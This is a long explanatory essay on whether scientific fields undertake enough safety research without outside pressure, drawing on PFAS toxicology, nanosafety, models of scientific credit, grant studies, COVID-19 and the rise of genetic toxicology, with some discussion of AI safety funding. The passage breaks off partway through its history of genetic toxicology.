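# Do academic fields produce enough safety research without outside prompting?

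## The question and what would count as an answer

Safety research helps prevent or limit harm from a technology or a line of scientific work. Examples include a toxicologist measuring what an industrial compound does to the immune system and a computer scientist finding a way to stop an AI system from helping someone build a weapon. Since at least the 1960s, scientists and science policy scholars have argued over whether researchers who choose their own problems will do the work that the rest of society needs. Safety research is a hard case because it can reveal dangers in the work a field depends on.

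Once a field learns that its work may cause harm, who studies the harm, and when? The perfluorinated alkylate substances (PFASs), a family of very persistent industrial chemicals, are one example. Manufacturers began commercial production in the 1950s. In 1978 an industry-sponsored study found lesions in the bone marrow, spleen and lymph nodes of monkeys that had received one of these chemicals, a sign of damage to the immune system. *Delayed discovery, dissemination, and decisions on intervention in environmental health* (Grandjean 2018) reports that the study did not reach the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and through it the public, until 2000. University researchers did little work on the health effects until about 2008, some thirty years after industry's private study, and they were helped by health examinations that a court had ordered in a contaminated part of the Ohio valley.

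The definition of safety research above depends on results, not motive. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) instead count a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. An aim is easy to establish, because authors usually state it. But a definition by aim includes well-meant studies from which nobody learns anything, and it excludes incidental safety work, which lowers a risk although somebody did it for another reason (an engineer makes a system more predictable because customers complained, say). Both are errors for anyone who wants to know how much protection society gets. Results are harder to establish, because nobody can judge them from a title and abstract, so large counts of safety papers mostly measure what authors say they are doing.

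The two definitions agree on how broad the subject is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want bias, privacy and misinformation to count alongside catastrophes. They care how the discipline is bounded because this affects who collaborates with whom and which researchers politicians treat as experts.

### Who counts as outside

Outside prompting is pressure, money or argument from people who are not working members of the field. It comes in degrees, and it helps to set them out from the most internal to the most external:

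1. Members of the field act on something that they found themselves.
2. Members organise against colleagues who would rather carry on as before.
3. Scholars from a nearby discipline take up the danger, as when a philosopher or a sociologist studies what engineers are building.
4. Advocates outside universities make the case, or funders pay for the work. Patient associations did this for rare "orphan" diseases, which medical and pharmaceutical researchers had long neglected. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*, an article on civil society groups in technology policy, treats those diseases as a case of "undone science", a term for problems that mainstream researchers have passed over.
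5. Governments and the public step in after a harm, as the court did in Ohio.

A philosopher who urges chemists to study a risk is hard to classify. The philosopher doesn't work in chemistry, so strictly this is outside prompting, but the philosopher is as much an academic as the chemists are. Someone in academia may therefore notice a problem that chemists have missed. Nearly all academic research also relies on outside money. A general grant whose holder picks the topic does not count as prompting, but a programme that pays only for work on a named risk does.

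Even with these distinctions, some people's work is hard to classify as inside or outside. In a hypothetical case, a microbiology professor reads a campaigner's book about laboratory accidents, finds it convincing, and gets money from a foundation to study how often such accidents happen. She publishes in her field's ordinary journals. Her papers count as inside work if sorted by the author's department, but as outside work if sorted by funder or by where the idea came from. Her doctoral student, who has never read the book, then continues the research on the department's own budget.

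It is more useful to ask the counterfactual question, what would have happened without a given cause, than to argue about how to label the professor. She might have come to the subject without the book, perhaps five years later, or run a smaller study without the grant. If she would never have thought of the topic but could have paid for the study from other funds, the campaigner made the difference and the foundation mostly did not.

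### What "enough" means

A field's safety research is adequate if there is enough of it, it covers the important problems, it is good enough, and it comes in time to reduce the harm in question. A field can pass one of these four tests while failing another badly.

Environmental science shows that a field can produce a large amount of research and still have poor coverage. Grandjean, Eriksen and colleagues (2011), in *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication*, counted how often substances appeared in 119,636 articles from 78 journals between 2000 and 2009. (The Matthew effect is the tendency of things that are already prominent to gather more attention.) Copper alone had 9,573 mentions and lead had 8,926. In 2006, the EPA had listed thirteen high-volume chemicals as priorities because it lacked data on their hazards and on people's exposure to them. All thirteen together had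 only 352 mentions in the decade, 242 of them for a single substance, and five never appeared. The list had little effect, as the yearly total was 36 before it came out and 39 in the three years after.

In *Does the scientific knowledge reflect the chemical diversity of environmental pollution?* (2021), Kristiansson, Coria and colleagues searched about 131,000 ecotoxicology papers for 18,928 chemicals that society uses or has used. They found mentions of 3,682, and 65 chemicals accounted for half of all mentions.

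A lopsided distribution is not in itself a failure, because people are still exposed to lead and, as Grandjean and colleagues grant, a well-studied substance can be a useful reference for work on others. Their finding has force because they compared the papers with a list drawn up by someone other than the researchers. Every judgement about coverage needs an outside standard of this kind. In medicine the usual standard is the burden of disease, and the diseases behind about 90 percent of the world's health problems received only about 10 percent of its biomedical research budget. Sarewitz and Pielke use this mismatch in *The Neglected Heart of Science Policy* to show that one can recognise a poor research portfolio without knowing what a perfect one would look like.

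People disagree about what counts as safety research, especially in AI. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) had a language model sort 69,290 conference papers into classes. They defined safety as work on topics such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, and put discrimination under ethics. Of the 2,182 papers in the safety class, eight mentioned race and none made it central. Part of that result follows from the sorting, since each paper could go into only one class and a paper mainly about discrimination would go to ethics. Silva and Oduro call the definitions their main design decision, and they object to the separation of the two classes. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, the ethics papers would also count as safety research, and the same conferences would appear to produce considerably more of it.

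The field's own members may be unable to settle such a dispute. The physicist Alvin Weinberg thought that specialists could judge how well they were doing their science, but that the reasons for doing it at all had to come from outside their specialism. He proposed technological, scientific and social merit as external criteria. In *Two open letters* (Weisskopf and Weinberg, 1964), Weisskopf accepted all three criteria but disagreed with Weinberg on one important point. If Weinberg was right, a field's members cannot judge on their own whether its research covers enough, however competent they are.

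Scientists had published a couple of hundred papers on the safety of nanomaterials before 2000 and more than 10,000 by 2014, but the toxicologist Krug (2014) judged in *Nanosafety Research* that most of them gave no clear statement on whether the materials were safe. Many teams never checked the size or purity of the particles they were testing. One group used so high a dose that clumped particles covered its cells in a layer 500 nanometres thick, which makes it hard to say what a normal amount would do. In another case, the apparent harm came from peroxides in an aged solvent. Krug relied on expert judgement rather than a count, because applying strict criteria to every paper would have taken years. A separate project that did apply strict criteria rejected up to 90 percent of the papers on some topics. The amount of safety research in this field is therefore much smaller if papers are classified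 by their results rather than their aims.

The last criterion is timing, and PFAS research did not meet it. The first study to follow children's responses to routine vaccines, from Grandjean's own group, came out in 2012 and linked a doubling of exposure to a drop of up to half in vaccine antibodies. By then the chemicals had been building up in the environment for about sixty years. Secrecy explains much of the delay, but not all of it. Companies withheld evidence for two decades or more, so outsiders could not study it. But Grandjean points out that even after 2000, when anyone could have asked the EPA for the 1978 monkey study, the researchers who began to test immune effects in animals did not refer to it.

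A field could pass all four tests without making anyone safer. Reducing many harms requires adequate research, but someone also has to act on it. Sarewitz and Pielke give the example of AIDS, where a large research effort produced effective drugs fairly quickly, but 90 percent of sufferers had no reasonable prospect of getting them when the two were writing.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

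Someone who says that a field "won't do safety research on its own" may mean that it would do none, some but too little, or enough but too late. Different evidence bears on each of these claims.

A single unprompted paper refutes the claim that a field would do no safety research without outside prompting. Hardly anyone defends that claim when pressed, but people often argue as if it were the one at issue. A critic who points to several hundred unprompted papers has refuted it but hasn't shown that several hundred are enough. That would require a standard for how much research is needed and a list of the topics it should cover. The PFAS story is good evidence that toxicologists looked late, but an advocate who cites it to prove they would never have looked claims too much, because they eventually did. Judging lateness requires a date by which the research had to exist to change a decision,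 and that date is often clear only afterwards.

The remedies differ as well. If a field would do no safety research on its own, somebody has to pay for it indefinitely. If it would do too little, a funder can fill the gaps. If it would do enough but late, it may need only an early push, and the funder can leave once the field's members have taken over.

### Four models, and what turns on them

Four models describe how a field comes to study its own dangers. In the self-correction model, researchers study a risk on their own once they can see evidence of it, so delay comes mainly from missing or concealed evidence. In the opportunity model, researchers study a risk when methods, data and professional credit make it rewarding to do so, however serious the risk is. A grave danger that nobody knows how to measure can therefore go unstudied for decades while a minor one with a cheap test gets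 many papers.

On the movement model, a risk gets studied when members of the field organise against the field's prevailing priorities. The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) call this a scientific/intellectual movement in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*. Frickel told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, that new ideas are necessary but not enough, so their champions have to build networks and alliances. On the outside-pressure model, a risk gets adequate study only when people outside the field push for the research or fund it. Members may know about the danger and even worry about it, but they stay with their other work until then.

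More than one of these can be true of the same field at different times. The number of AI safety papers has risen since 2019, but such a rise is consistent with all four, so telling them apart requires evidence about who acted first and what had changed just before.

Advocates and funders would spend their effort differently under each model. If they believe in self-correction, they should work on making evidence public, for instance through rules that make companies disclose their own test results. Under the opportunity model, they would do better to pay for instruments, data sets and prizes, since more warnings about a danger that nobody can measure will not produce many papers. Under the movement model, they should back the dissenters already inside the field, and under the outside-pressure model they should seek steady funding and, where that fails, legislation.

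People who fund AI safety have debated this question. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, took up AI safety in large part because so few people seemed to be working on it. One of its advice organisations, 80,000 Hours, put the number in 2017 at fewer than 100 worldwide. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an essay addressed to the movement, responded that academics in adjacent areas were already contributing at least as much as the movement, to within an order of magnitude. If so, the problem was less neglected than funders believed, and each additional dollar they gave would achieve less.

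In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in August 2019, Shah estimated a roughly 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even with no further intervention from those who give special weight to the long-run future. Shah was then a doctoral student working on AI safety at Berkeley. He called the figure extremely rough, and one of his main reasons for it was that he expected AI researchers to correct safety problems as they appeared. Even at face value, the estimate leaves about a 10 percent chance of extinction from this cause. That is enough to justify more work, so someone can largely agree that researchers will correct safety problems themselves and still want to fund safety research.

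The answer also bears on how far a field can be left to govern itself. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1962 that science works best as a self-regulating community, and that steering it towards outside purposes only diverts it from advancing knowledge. Sarewitz and Pielke reply that scientists may efficiently produce knowledge that nobody can use, and that political pressure from interested groups has often decided what researchers study. But they do not treat such pressure as a cure. A group that lobbies for research may misjudge what would help it, or may capture the benefits at the expense of people with no lobby, so a field's failure to govern itself does not show that outsiders will choose better.

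## How researchers choose problems and what it costs to move them

Most academic scientists choose their own topics, within the limits of what funders will pay for and journals will publish. Whether they study a danger depends a good deal on what they would gain from the work and what they would lose by changing subject. Philosophers and sociologists have argued about the gains since the 1950s. Economists have only recently estimated the losses from changing subject, and found them to be large.

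### The reward for being first

Scientists usually publish their results rather than sell them. Colleagues cite the work, and a reputation built on citations brings jobs, grants and prizes. The sociologist Robert K. Merton described this system in the late 1950s. In his account, as summarised in *The reward system of science*, the institution of science exists to extend certified knowledge, and it rewards people who follow the norms that serve that purpose. Credit depends mainly on priority, so the first person to make a discovery gets the prestige and anyone who comes second gets little or nothing, even if the race was close. Merton likened this to property, because scientists feel that a discovery belongs to the person who made it first.

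Polanyi (1962) argued in *The Republic of Science* that scientists avoid duplication and gaps, without anyone assigning topics, by watching one another. He compared them to a group of helpers putting together a very large jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes an equal share of the pieces and works alone, few of the pieces will fit together, but if they all work in sight of each other, someone can see the next possible step each time a piece goes in. Scientists do the same by reading each other's published results. Polanyi thought a central authority would ruin this coordination, because the group could then achieve no more than the one person directing it.

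Polanyi argued that each scientist looks for a problem that is neither too hard nor too easy, and judges its importance by the profession's standards. He listed three standards, which were plausibility, scientific value (accuracy, systematic importance and the intrinsic interest of the subject) and originality. He did not include usefulness to people outside science, which fits his objection to steering research, and he wanted funding moved away from areas that produced little of scientific merit. A field that worked this way would study its own hazards only when they made good science.

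Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, showed that scientists who follow their best judgement may not spread themselves sensibly over the available work, as Polanyi had assumed they would. He imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule and can either take X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. They all agree that X-rays give any single chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. If only model-building can reveal the structure, they never find it.

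Now suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone who uses the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. The X-ray method is likely to succeed, but many chemists would share the chance at the prize. Model-building is less likely to succeed, but so few chemists use it that at some point switching to it gives a chemist a better chance of winning. Under certain conditions, these selfish chemists end up close to the split that a well-informed planner would have chosen. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, made a similar case for the priority rule. He thought it worked especially well where a second success adds little to the first, which he considered normal in science.

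The result depends on two key assumptions, that scientists know how many colleagues are working on each approach and how likely each approach is to succeed. The philosophers Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg found that slightly weakening these assumptions makes the models behave quite differently, according to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of their project. Kitcher had expected this objection, and replied that a rough sense that too many people are doing the same thing might be enough. Strevens himself later looked for ways the rule could go wrong. His *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) examines several causes of herding, where one research programme attracts far more people than it should. Each newcomer's share of the credit shrinks as a programme gets more crowded, which limits herding but does not fully undo the excess.

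### Why safety may be left out

In all of these models, the credit for solving a problem is assumed to be related to the problem's value. For safety research the relation is often weak, because researchers get credit from their colleagues, and most of the people who benefit are outside the field. A chemist who shows that a solvent damages the liver protects factory workers, but they don't write the papers that would cite the work. Other chemists who rely on the solvent may even be worse off.

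Prevention is also hard to see. If a study leads a manufacturer to change a design and this prevents an accident, nobody can point to the accident that didn't happen. Discovering a dramatic and unexpected hazard scores very well on Polanyi's criterion of originality and can make a career. But somebody also has to do the routine checking that mostly finds nothing, which does much less for a career. The neglected chemicals on the EPA's priority list are probably an example. Testing one of them and finding it harmless would have been useful, but the resulting paper would have been dull.

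Strevens's condition about second successes fails here too. One study that finds a chemical harmless is weak evidence, and a second and third add real protection, whereas nobody needs to discover the structure of a molecule twice. Romero (2017) argues in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that the priority rule systematically discourages replication, and that Kitcher and Strevens could overlook this because they implicitly assumed that published findings would hold up. The careful checking that Krug found missing from many nanomaterial studies takes time, and under a priority rule researchers who do it risk coming second.

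The criterion of plausibility may also do some damage. Polanyi described how Lord Rayleigh published simple experiments in 1947 that seemed to show hydrogen atoms giving up far more energy to a metal wire than physicists thought possible. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no mistake in the work but ignored it anyway, and he thought they had missed nothing. That is a reasonable way to treat surprising claims about hydrogen, but researchers will tend to treat a surprising claim that a common material is dangerous the same way. If that claim is true, people will go on being exposed until someone takes it seriously.

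Some research questions have no one asking for an answer. Even the research that Frickel, the sociologist David Hess and colleagues call "undone science" has advocates, because the term refers to work that social movements or other civil society groups think is worth doing. Patients with a neglected disease can find each other and lobby. The future victims of an accident that has not happened don't know who they are, so they can't organize, and no one may ever call the research they need undone. The term needs careful use, because anyone who wants a topic studied can call it undone, even if scientists avoid it because it is unpromising.

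Companies sometimes have commercial reasons to fund safety work, and some safety problems are fascinating in their own right. But the work that earns researchers more credit can differ from the work that provides more protection, and when it does, they have a reason to choose the work that earns more credit.

### An illustration: 100 researchers and two problems

How much does a gap in credit matter? The numbers in this illustration are invented, and the assumptions are close to Kitcher's. A field has 100 researchers and two problems, one ordinary and one about safety. Society would gain equally from a solution to either. If n people work on a problem, the chance that they solve it is

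p(n) = 1 − exp(−0.02n)

One person has about a 2 percent chance of solving a problem, 50 people have a 63 percent chance, and all 100 have an 86 percent chance, so each extra person helps less than the one before. The best split between the two problems is 50/50, because moving anyone from one to the other loses a little more on the first than it gains on the second.

When researchers choose between the two problems themselves, their choices depend on the credit they expect. Solving a problem brings credit V, and each of the n people working on it is equally likely to get that credit. Each can therefore expect V·p(n)/n, where p(n) is the chance that the problem is solved. People move to the problem with the higher expected credit until the two are equal or one problem has nobody left.

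| Credit for the ordinary problem compared with the safety problem | People on the safety problem | Chance of solving the ordinary problem | Chance of solving the safety problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 | 63% | 63% |
| Twice as much | 9 | 84% | 16% |
| Three times as much | 0 | 86% | 0% |

In the middle row, each of the 91 people on the ordinary problem can expect 2 × 0.838/91 units of credit, and each of the nine on the safety problem can expect 0.165/9. Both come to about 0.018, so nobody gains by moving. The safety problem loses its last researcher once solving the ordinary problem earns about 2.3 times as much credit as solving the safety problem.

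The split is poor because a researcher's share of the credit doesn't match how much he or she improves the chance of a solution. The 91st person on the ordinary problem raises the chance of solving it by about a third of a percentage point, but would raise the chance of solving the safety problem by about 1.7 points, five times as much. Yet that person gets an equal share of the expected credit for the ordinary problem, even though the other 90 would have earned most of that credit anyway.

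For the same reason, giving credit strictly in proportion to social value would not fully correct how researchers divide themselves between problems. Suppose the ordinary problem is twice as valuable to society as the safety problem. The best arrangement would put about 33 people on the safety problem, but credit would attract only nine. A planner would assign no one to the safety problem only if the ordinary problem were worth more than e² (about 7.4) times as much.

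How bad the outcome is depends on how quickly effort solves a problem. If the exponent were 0.2 instead of 0.02, a handful of people would make good progress on either problem. Even if the other problem earned twice the credit, about 33 people would still work on safety, enough to make a solution almost certain. This is the favourable case Kitcher had in mind, in which a small group can solve each problem and self-interest spreads researchers well. It spreads them badly when problems need many people.

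Kitcher also considered problems on which researchers achieve almost nothing until enough of them are involved. In a variant of the illustration, both problems bring the same credit and 40 people are enough to solve either for certain, but progress follows an S-shaped curve that is slow at the start. If all 100 researchers begin on the ordinary problem, each can expect one hundredth of the credit. The first to leave could expect less than a fifth of that, so nobody leaves. Six people moving together would do slightly better than by staying. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director who can move a whole group to a new problem. A new safety topic with no shared methods or data probably looks like this to the first person who considers it.

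Some real researchers care about more than credit and will study a danger because it worries them, so a forecast of zero is too low. Suppose ten of the 100 would work on the safety problem regardless of credit. If the ordinary problem brings three times as much credit, these ten raise the chance of a solution from zero to 18 percent. If it brings twice as much, they mostly replace the nine who would have worked on the safety problem for credit, and the total rises only from nine to ten. An advocate who recruited those ten could therefore have made a large difference or almost none. Counting safety researchers would not show which, because the total would be nearly the same in both cases.

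### The pivot penalty

Unlike the researchers in the illustration, real researchers who change subject have to learn a new literature, acquire new methods and find new collaborators, and established experts will judge their results. Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, used 25.8 million papers to measure what happens to scientists' work when they change topic. For each paper, they compared the journals in its reference list with the journals the author had cited in earlier work. A pivot of 0 means the new paper draws on the same journals in the same proportions, and a pivot of 1 means it draws on none of them.

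Of the papers with the smallest pivots from the researchers' earlier work, 7.4 percent were among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2 percent of those with the largest pivots. This penalty appears across nearly all of science and has become steeper over the past five decades.

This comparison could mislead, because people who move may differ from people who stay. A scientist whose line of work has stopped producing results has more reason to leave it, and might have written weak papers in any field. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at unexpected events that pushed scientists out of an area or pulled them into a new one, and found a penalty there too. That makes it much more likely that moving itself carries a penalty, though it may be smaller than the gap between 7.4 and 2.2 percent.

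In the illustration, even a modest penalty for switching has a large effect. Suppose all 100 researchers start on the ordinary problem, which offers twice as much credit as the safety problem. With no penalty, the first to switch would gain about 15 percent in expected credit, and nine would move in all. A penalty above about 13 percent of what the safety problem offers would keep everyone where they are. If switching cut a researcher's chances by 70 percent, the full gap between the smallest and largest pivots, nobody would leave even if the two problems offered equal credit.

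Citations measure credit, and a safety paper that few people cite may still protect many people. The citation penalty for changing topics is therefore better evidence of what researchers will choose to study than of how much their work would benefit others. The penalty also depends on how far the new topic is from a researcher's existing work. A toxicologist who already tests chemicals on immune cells hardly moves by testing one more chemical, while a computer scientist who has spent ten years making models more accurate moves very far by studying how governments could verify a treaty on AI. We should expect a field to take up the nearby parts of its safety problem first and leave the distant parts, perhaps with little regard to how serious each part is.

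If researchers lose more by changing topic now than they did in the 1970s, a field's quick response to a new danger back then is a somewhat optimistic guide to how a field would respond today.

AI tools could make it easier for researchers to move to new problems, since a model can explain an unfamiliar literature to a newcomer in an afternoon, but early evidence suggests the opposite effect. FQxI's *Risky Business*, an article from an institute that funds research on foundational questions in physics, describes a study of 41 million papers by James Evans and colleagues. Researchers who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who did not, and the tools favoured well-established fields over new ideas. The papers all predate the models of late 2026, so the pattern may not last.

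### What a grant can buy

If credit draws researchers away from safety, a funder can try to attract them with money. Most grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, go to projects that scientists propose themselves. But the NIH also issues targeted calls on many topics, each of which sets aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies.

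For each NIH funding call, Myers, an economist at Harvard, measured how similar a scientist's earlier publications were to the research the NIH wanted. He then looked at which competitions scientists entered and how much money each offered. Scientists who pass up a call on a distant topic for one that offers less money but is closer to their past work reveal how much they dislike changing topics. A chart of the results published by the American Economic Association shows that both similarity and money affected which competitions scientists entered, but similarity mattered much more.

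Myers estimates in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, a summary for general readers, that it costs roughly $4 million to get a scientist to change their work by 30 percent, a size of change that is common in his data. None of the NIH's usual grants is that large. He attributes the high cost to the long and highly specialised training of modern biomedical scientists.

Myers also measured how the grants affected the winners' research. To separate the effect of the money from the fact that better scientists win more grants, he compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. This is discouraging for a funder who hopes to support a field early and then leave, though some fields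 may keep going on their own.

Targeted funding can still be worthwhile. The $4 million is the cost of moving a scientist a considerable distance from their current work, and a funder can often find people who are already close to the topic. Myers found that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset, because the scientists who pursue these grants are more productive. A safety programme could therefore get good research while hardly changing anyone's direction. It will do much less for a topic if no scientists work on anything close to it.

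Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked professors at major US research institutions how they would use a hypothetical grant whose size and length were varied at random. Changing either by a realistic 15 to 30 percent shifted the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not others, more willing to take risks. Professors offered larger grants leaned towards expanding their current work, while those offered smaller ones were more inclined to try something less related to it. Neither size nor length affected how much attention they planned to give to accuracy and reliability, which suggests that more generous funding may not make safety studies more reliable. These are stated intentions, and people may act differently with real money.

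Research directions look less rigid in interviews. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical scientists, who said that research often changes course between the grant and the publication because an experiment fails or gives an odd result, or a collaborator brings a new technique. One scientist compared some funders to trains, which reach only the planned destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore. Coburn concludes that funders who want to change the direction of research will probably have to do more than fund work on a problem, for example by tolerating changes of plan and offering longer-term security.

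I think these findings fit with Myers's.

Scientists often change direction, usually to a nearby topic where they have seen an opportunity themselves. Moving them to a topic someone else has chosen is expensive. Myers adds that he knows of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. Funders nearly always pay for results, and a scientist who spends a year learning a new subject has none to show.

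### The rush to study COVID-19

Many scientists changed topics within months in 2020. *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* reports a survey in which about a third of respondents worked on COVID-19 that year. The shift was smaller among early-career researchers. In *The pandemic and changes in early career researchers' career prospects*, 23.2 percent had changed their focus to do pandemic research and 71.8 percent had not. Hill and colleagues found that COVID-19 papers tended to be further from researchers' earlier work, with a median pivot of 0.82, against 0.60 for other papers.

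The scientific response to COVID-19 seems to strongly support the self-correction model. The danger was obvious to everyone, and scientists from many fields began working on the virus without needing to be persuaded. They moved faster than one would expect given the pivot penalty, and vaccines were developed in record time.

But almost everything else that could lead a scientist to switch problems changed in the same few months. Governments and the public were desperate for results, and a great deal of money was available to produce them. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research* notes that COVID-19 preprints attracted more attention and citations than others, so for once researchers could earn more credit by working on the danger. It also became harder to stay on existing projects. Many researchers switched because studying the virus was the only way to reopen their laboratories,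 according to *Using Scientific Articles on COVID-19 to Introduce the Nature of Scientific Knowledge*, and several of Coburn's interviewees mentioned malaria researchers whose institutions had redeployed them to COVID-19.

In the first three months of each pandemic, scientists published five times as many papers on COVID-19 as on H1N1 swine flu. Both diseases were visible to everyone, so visibility alone doesn't determine the size of the response. But swine flu was milder, and someone who thinks fields correct themselves could argue that scientists rightly judged it less serious. The comparison can't separate the effect of seriousness from that of outside demand, because both were greater for COVID-19.

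The pandemic also differed from the dangers that matter most here. The virus did not come from the ordinary work of the economists, chemists and computer scientists who began to study it, and their papers on it did not threaten anyone's research programme. It killed people within weeks, and anyone could follow the death toll. Scientists have much less reason to set aside their other work for a risk that builds up over decades or may never materialise.

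Speed did not guarantee quality. Hill and colleagues found that the pivot penalty held during the pandemic, and *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* warns that many of the new authors may have lacked the right background and that hasty work may have low validity. Other research also suffered. The share of scientists who started no new projects rose from about 9 percent in 2019 to about 27 percent in 2020, although those who worked on COVID-19 reported almost no fall in their output. By July 2020, some 1,200 clinical trials had stopped for pandemic-related reasons. Lockdowns explain much of this, but some of the effort spent on COVID-19 must have come from other work that also protects people.

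The response to COVID-19 is good evidence that scientists can overcome the difficulty of switching research topics when their reasons are strong enough. It provides much less evidence about whether they would switch to address a danger that only they could see.

### Newcomers

These drawbacks of switching all fall on researchers who already have a subject. A doctoral student has little to abandon, and someone who trains in a safety topic from the start doesn't have to switch at all. On this view, a field can change direction through new recruits even if none of its current members change their minds. *Some remark on the division of cognitive labor* concludes that because switching always has drawbacks, planning who gets trained and recruited is central to dividing scientific work efficiently.

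The reply is a good one, and some evidence supports it. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) followed people who changed field when they applied for a PhD. How far they had moved made no significant difference to how many papers they published after enrolling or how often others cited those papers. The penalty that Hill and colleagues found in established scientists' work did not appear in this group.

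Even at this stage, though, applicants who had made an average-sized pivot were between 0.4 and 1.05 percentage points less likely to get in, depending on what else the analysis took into account. Those who enrolled graduated at a rate about 11 percent lower at any given time than students who had stayed in their field. So newcomers avoid these disadvantages only if they began in the new topic as undergraduates, which requires a department that already teaches it, and there may be none for a danger that a field has only just noticed.

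Replacement is also slow in a field of constant size. If the 100 researchers in the illustration each have a 30-year career, about three leave and are replaced each year. Even if every newcomer chose the safety problem, getting 50 people working on it would take 15 years. A growing field can shift much faster. If the field doubled in five years, newcomers could supply 100 people without any of the original researchers switching problems.

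Newcomers want jobs, and the established researchers who hire them judge candidates by the usual standards. If an ordinary problem earns three times as much credit as one in a new topic, a student who is free to choose either has the same reason as everyone else to pick the ordinary one. Training people in the new topic spares them the effort of switching but doesn't change the difference in credit. Newcomers will stay only if someone creates the posts, journals and prizes that make the topic worth a career.

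## How a new research field forms and spreads

The people best placed to create posts, journals and prizes for a new topic usually made their careers in older ones. Frickel and Gross tried to explain when some of them do it anyway in their theory of scientific/intellectual movements. The theory covers only collective efforts to pursue research that other scholars resist. If a few toxicologists start testing a new class of compounds and nobody objects, they are doing ordinary research, which the theory doesn't cover. The theory therefore describes how a struggle over safety research tends to go, but it can't show that such research always needs one.

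A movement in this sense has a programme that its core members knowingly share, and it lasts for a limited time. It is political because its success would change who gets jobs, money and attention within a field. Its members mostly edit journals, organise conferences and hire people, and they rarely do anything that looks like protest.

### Four propositions

Frickel and Gross think a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars have complaints about the direction of their field. They doubt that anyone would risk their reputation by breaking with colleagues purely to get ahead, so a real grievance has to come first. Senior scholars can act on a grievance most safely, because a few badly received papers might end a postdoc's career but not a tenured professor's.

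The second proposition is that movements do better when they can get resources, above all money, jobs and places to publish. Members have to keep teaching and applying for grants while they build something new. A poor job market can help at the start because it encourages dissent, but a movement eventually needs secure posts for its members.

Third, a movement needs places where its members can spend time with possible recruits, such as laboratories, conferences and research retreats. Departments with graduate programmes are especially useful, because they bring in newcomers.

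The last proposition is that members have to frame their ideas to fit both the concerns and the self-image of the people they want to recruit. Someone who takes pride in careful experiments will join a programme that seems to be about careful experiments. Members also tell a story about the movement's origins and explain how it differs from its rivals.

### Genetic toxicology

A year before the theory appeared, *Chemical Consequences* (Frickel, 2004) gave a detailed history of one such movement, genetic toxicology, the study of how chemicals and other agents damage genes. The field's basic discovery dates from 1941, when the geneticist Charlotte Auerbach and the pharmacologist John Michael Robson, working on mustard gas in Edinburgh, found that a chemical could cause mutations. For the next two decades, geneticists used such chemicals mainly as tools, damaging a gene in a fruit fly or a bacterium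 to find out what the gene did. They paid little attention to what similar chemicals might be doing outside the laboratory.

In the late 1960s a small group of geneticists began to warn that synthetic chemicals might be causing mutations, and in 1968 one of them spoke of a "genetic emergency". People were eating, wearing and spraying thousands of synthetic compounds that everyone presumed safe, but the standard toxicology tests did not look for mutations. Genetic damage to sperm or egg cells could pass to children and stay in the population for generations.

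The Environmental Mutagen Society, founded early in 1969, had 87 members that June and 452 a year later. By the end of 1970 it had held a meeting for 268 people and helped set up a registry of chemicals known to cause mutations. By 1976 scientists on three continents had started eight sister societies and four journals. That year the US Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which included mutation testing in the EPA's requirements for new chemicals, so companies had to pay for work that genetic toxicologists knew how to do.

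The case fits the four propositions well, though the first needs some care. High-status geneticists did complain. Lederberg (1969), a Nobel laureate with a column in the Washington Post, reported that his colleagues were speaking up about genetic hazards "more and more pointedly", and admitted that not many years earlier he had kept his own thinking in compartments. But he had been worried for much longer. In *Some Early Stirrings (1950 ff.) of Concern About Environmental Mutagens* (1997), Lederberg published letters he had exchanged around 1950 with Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations. No movement formed for nearly twenty years after those letters, so private worry among eminent geneticists was evidently not enough to start one. Perhaps it doesn't even count as a complaint in Frickel and Gross's sense, since neither man was yet organising against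 what other geneticists were doing.

By 1969, funding for basic research in the US was tightening. Federal support fell by 10 percent in real terms between 1968 and 1971, and Congress increasingly wanted research with visible benefits. The biology division of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had grown large on government money for radiation research. Its founding director, Alexander Hollaender, had good contacts in Washington, and he and his colleagues used the tighter funding as a reason to move towards environmental health. In terms of the earlier illustration with 100 researchers, the ordinary problem had begun to bring in less money, so they gave up less by leaving it.

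The founders recruited through symposia, technical workshops and training courses. Some of the first students had entered graduate school partly to avoid the Vietnam draft, and many biologists of that generation were already politically active. Daniel Little, a philosopher of social science, points out in *The sociology of scientific discipline formation* (2019), a post on the blog Understanding Society, that campus activists created demand for the research and also influenced the people who became the researchers.

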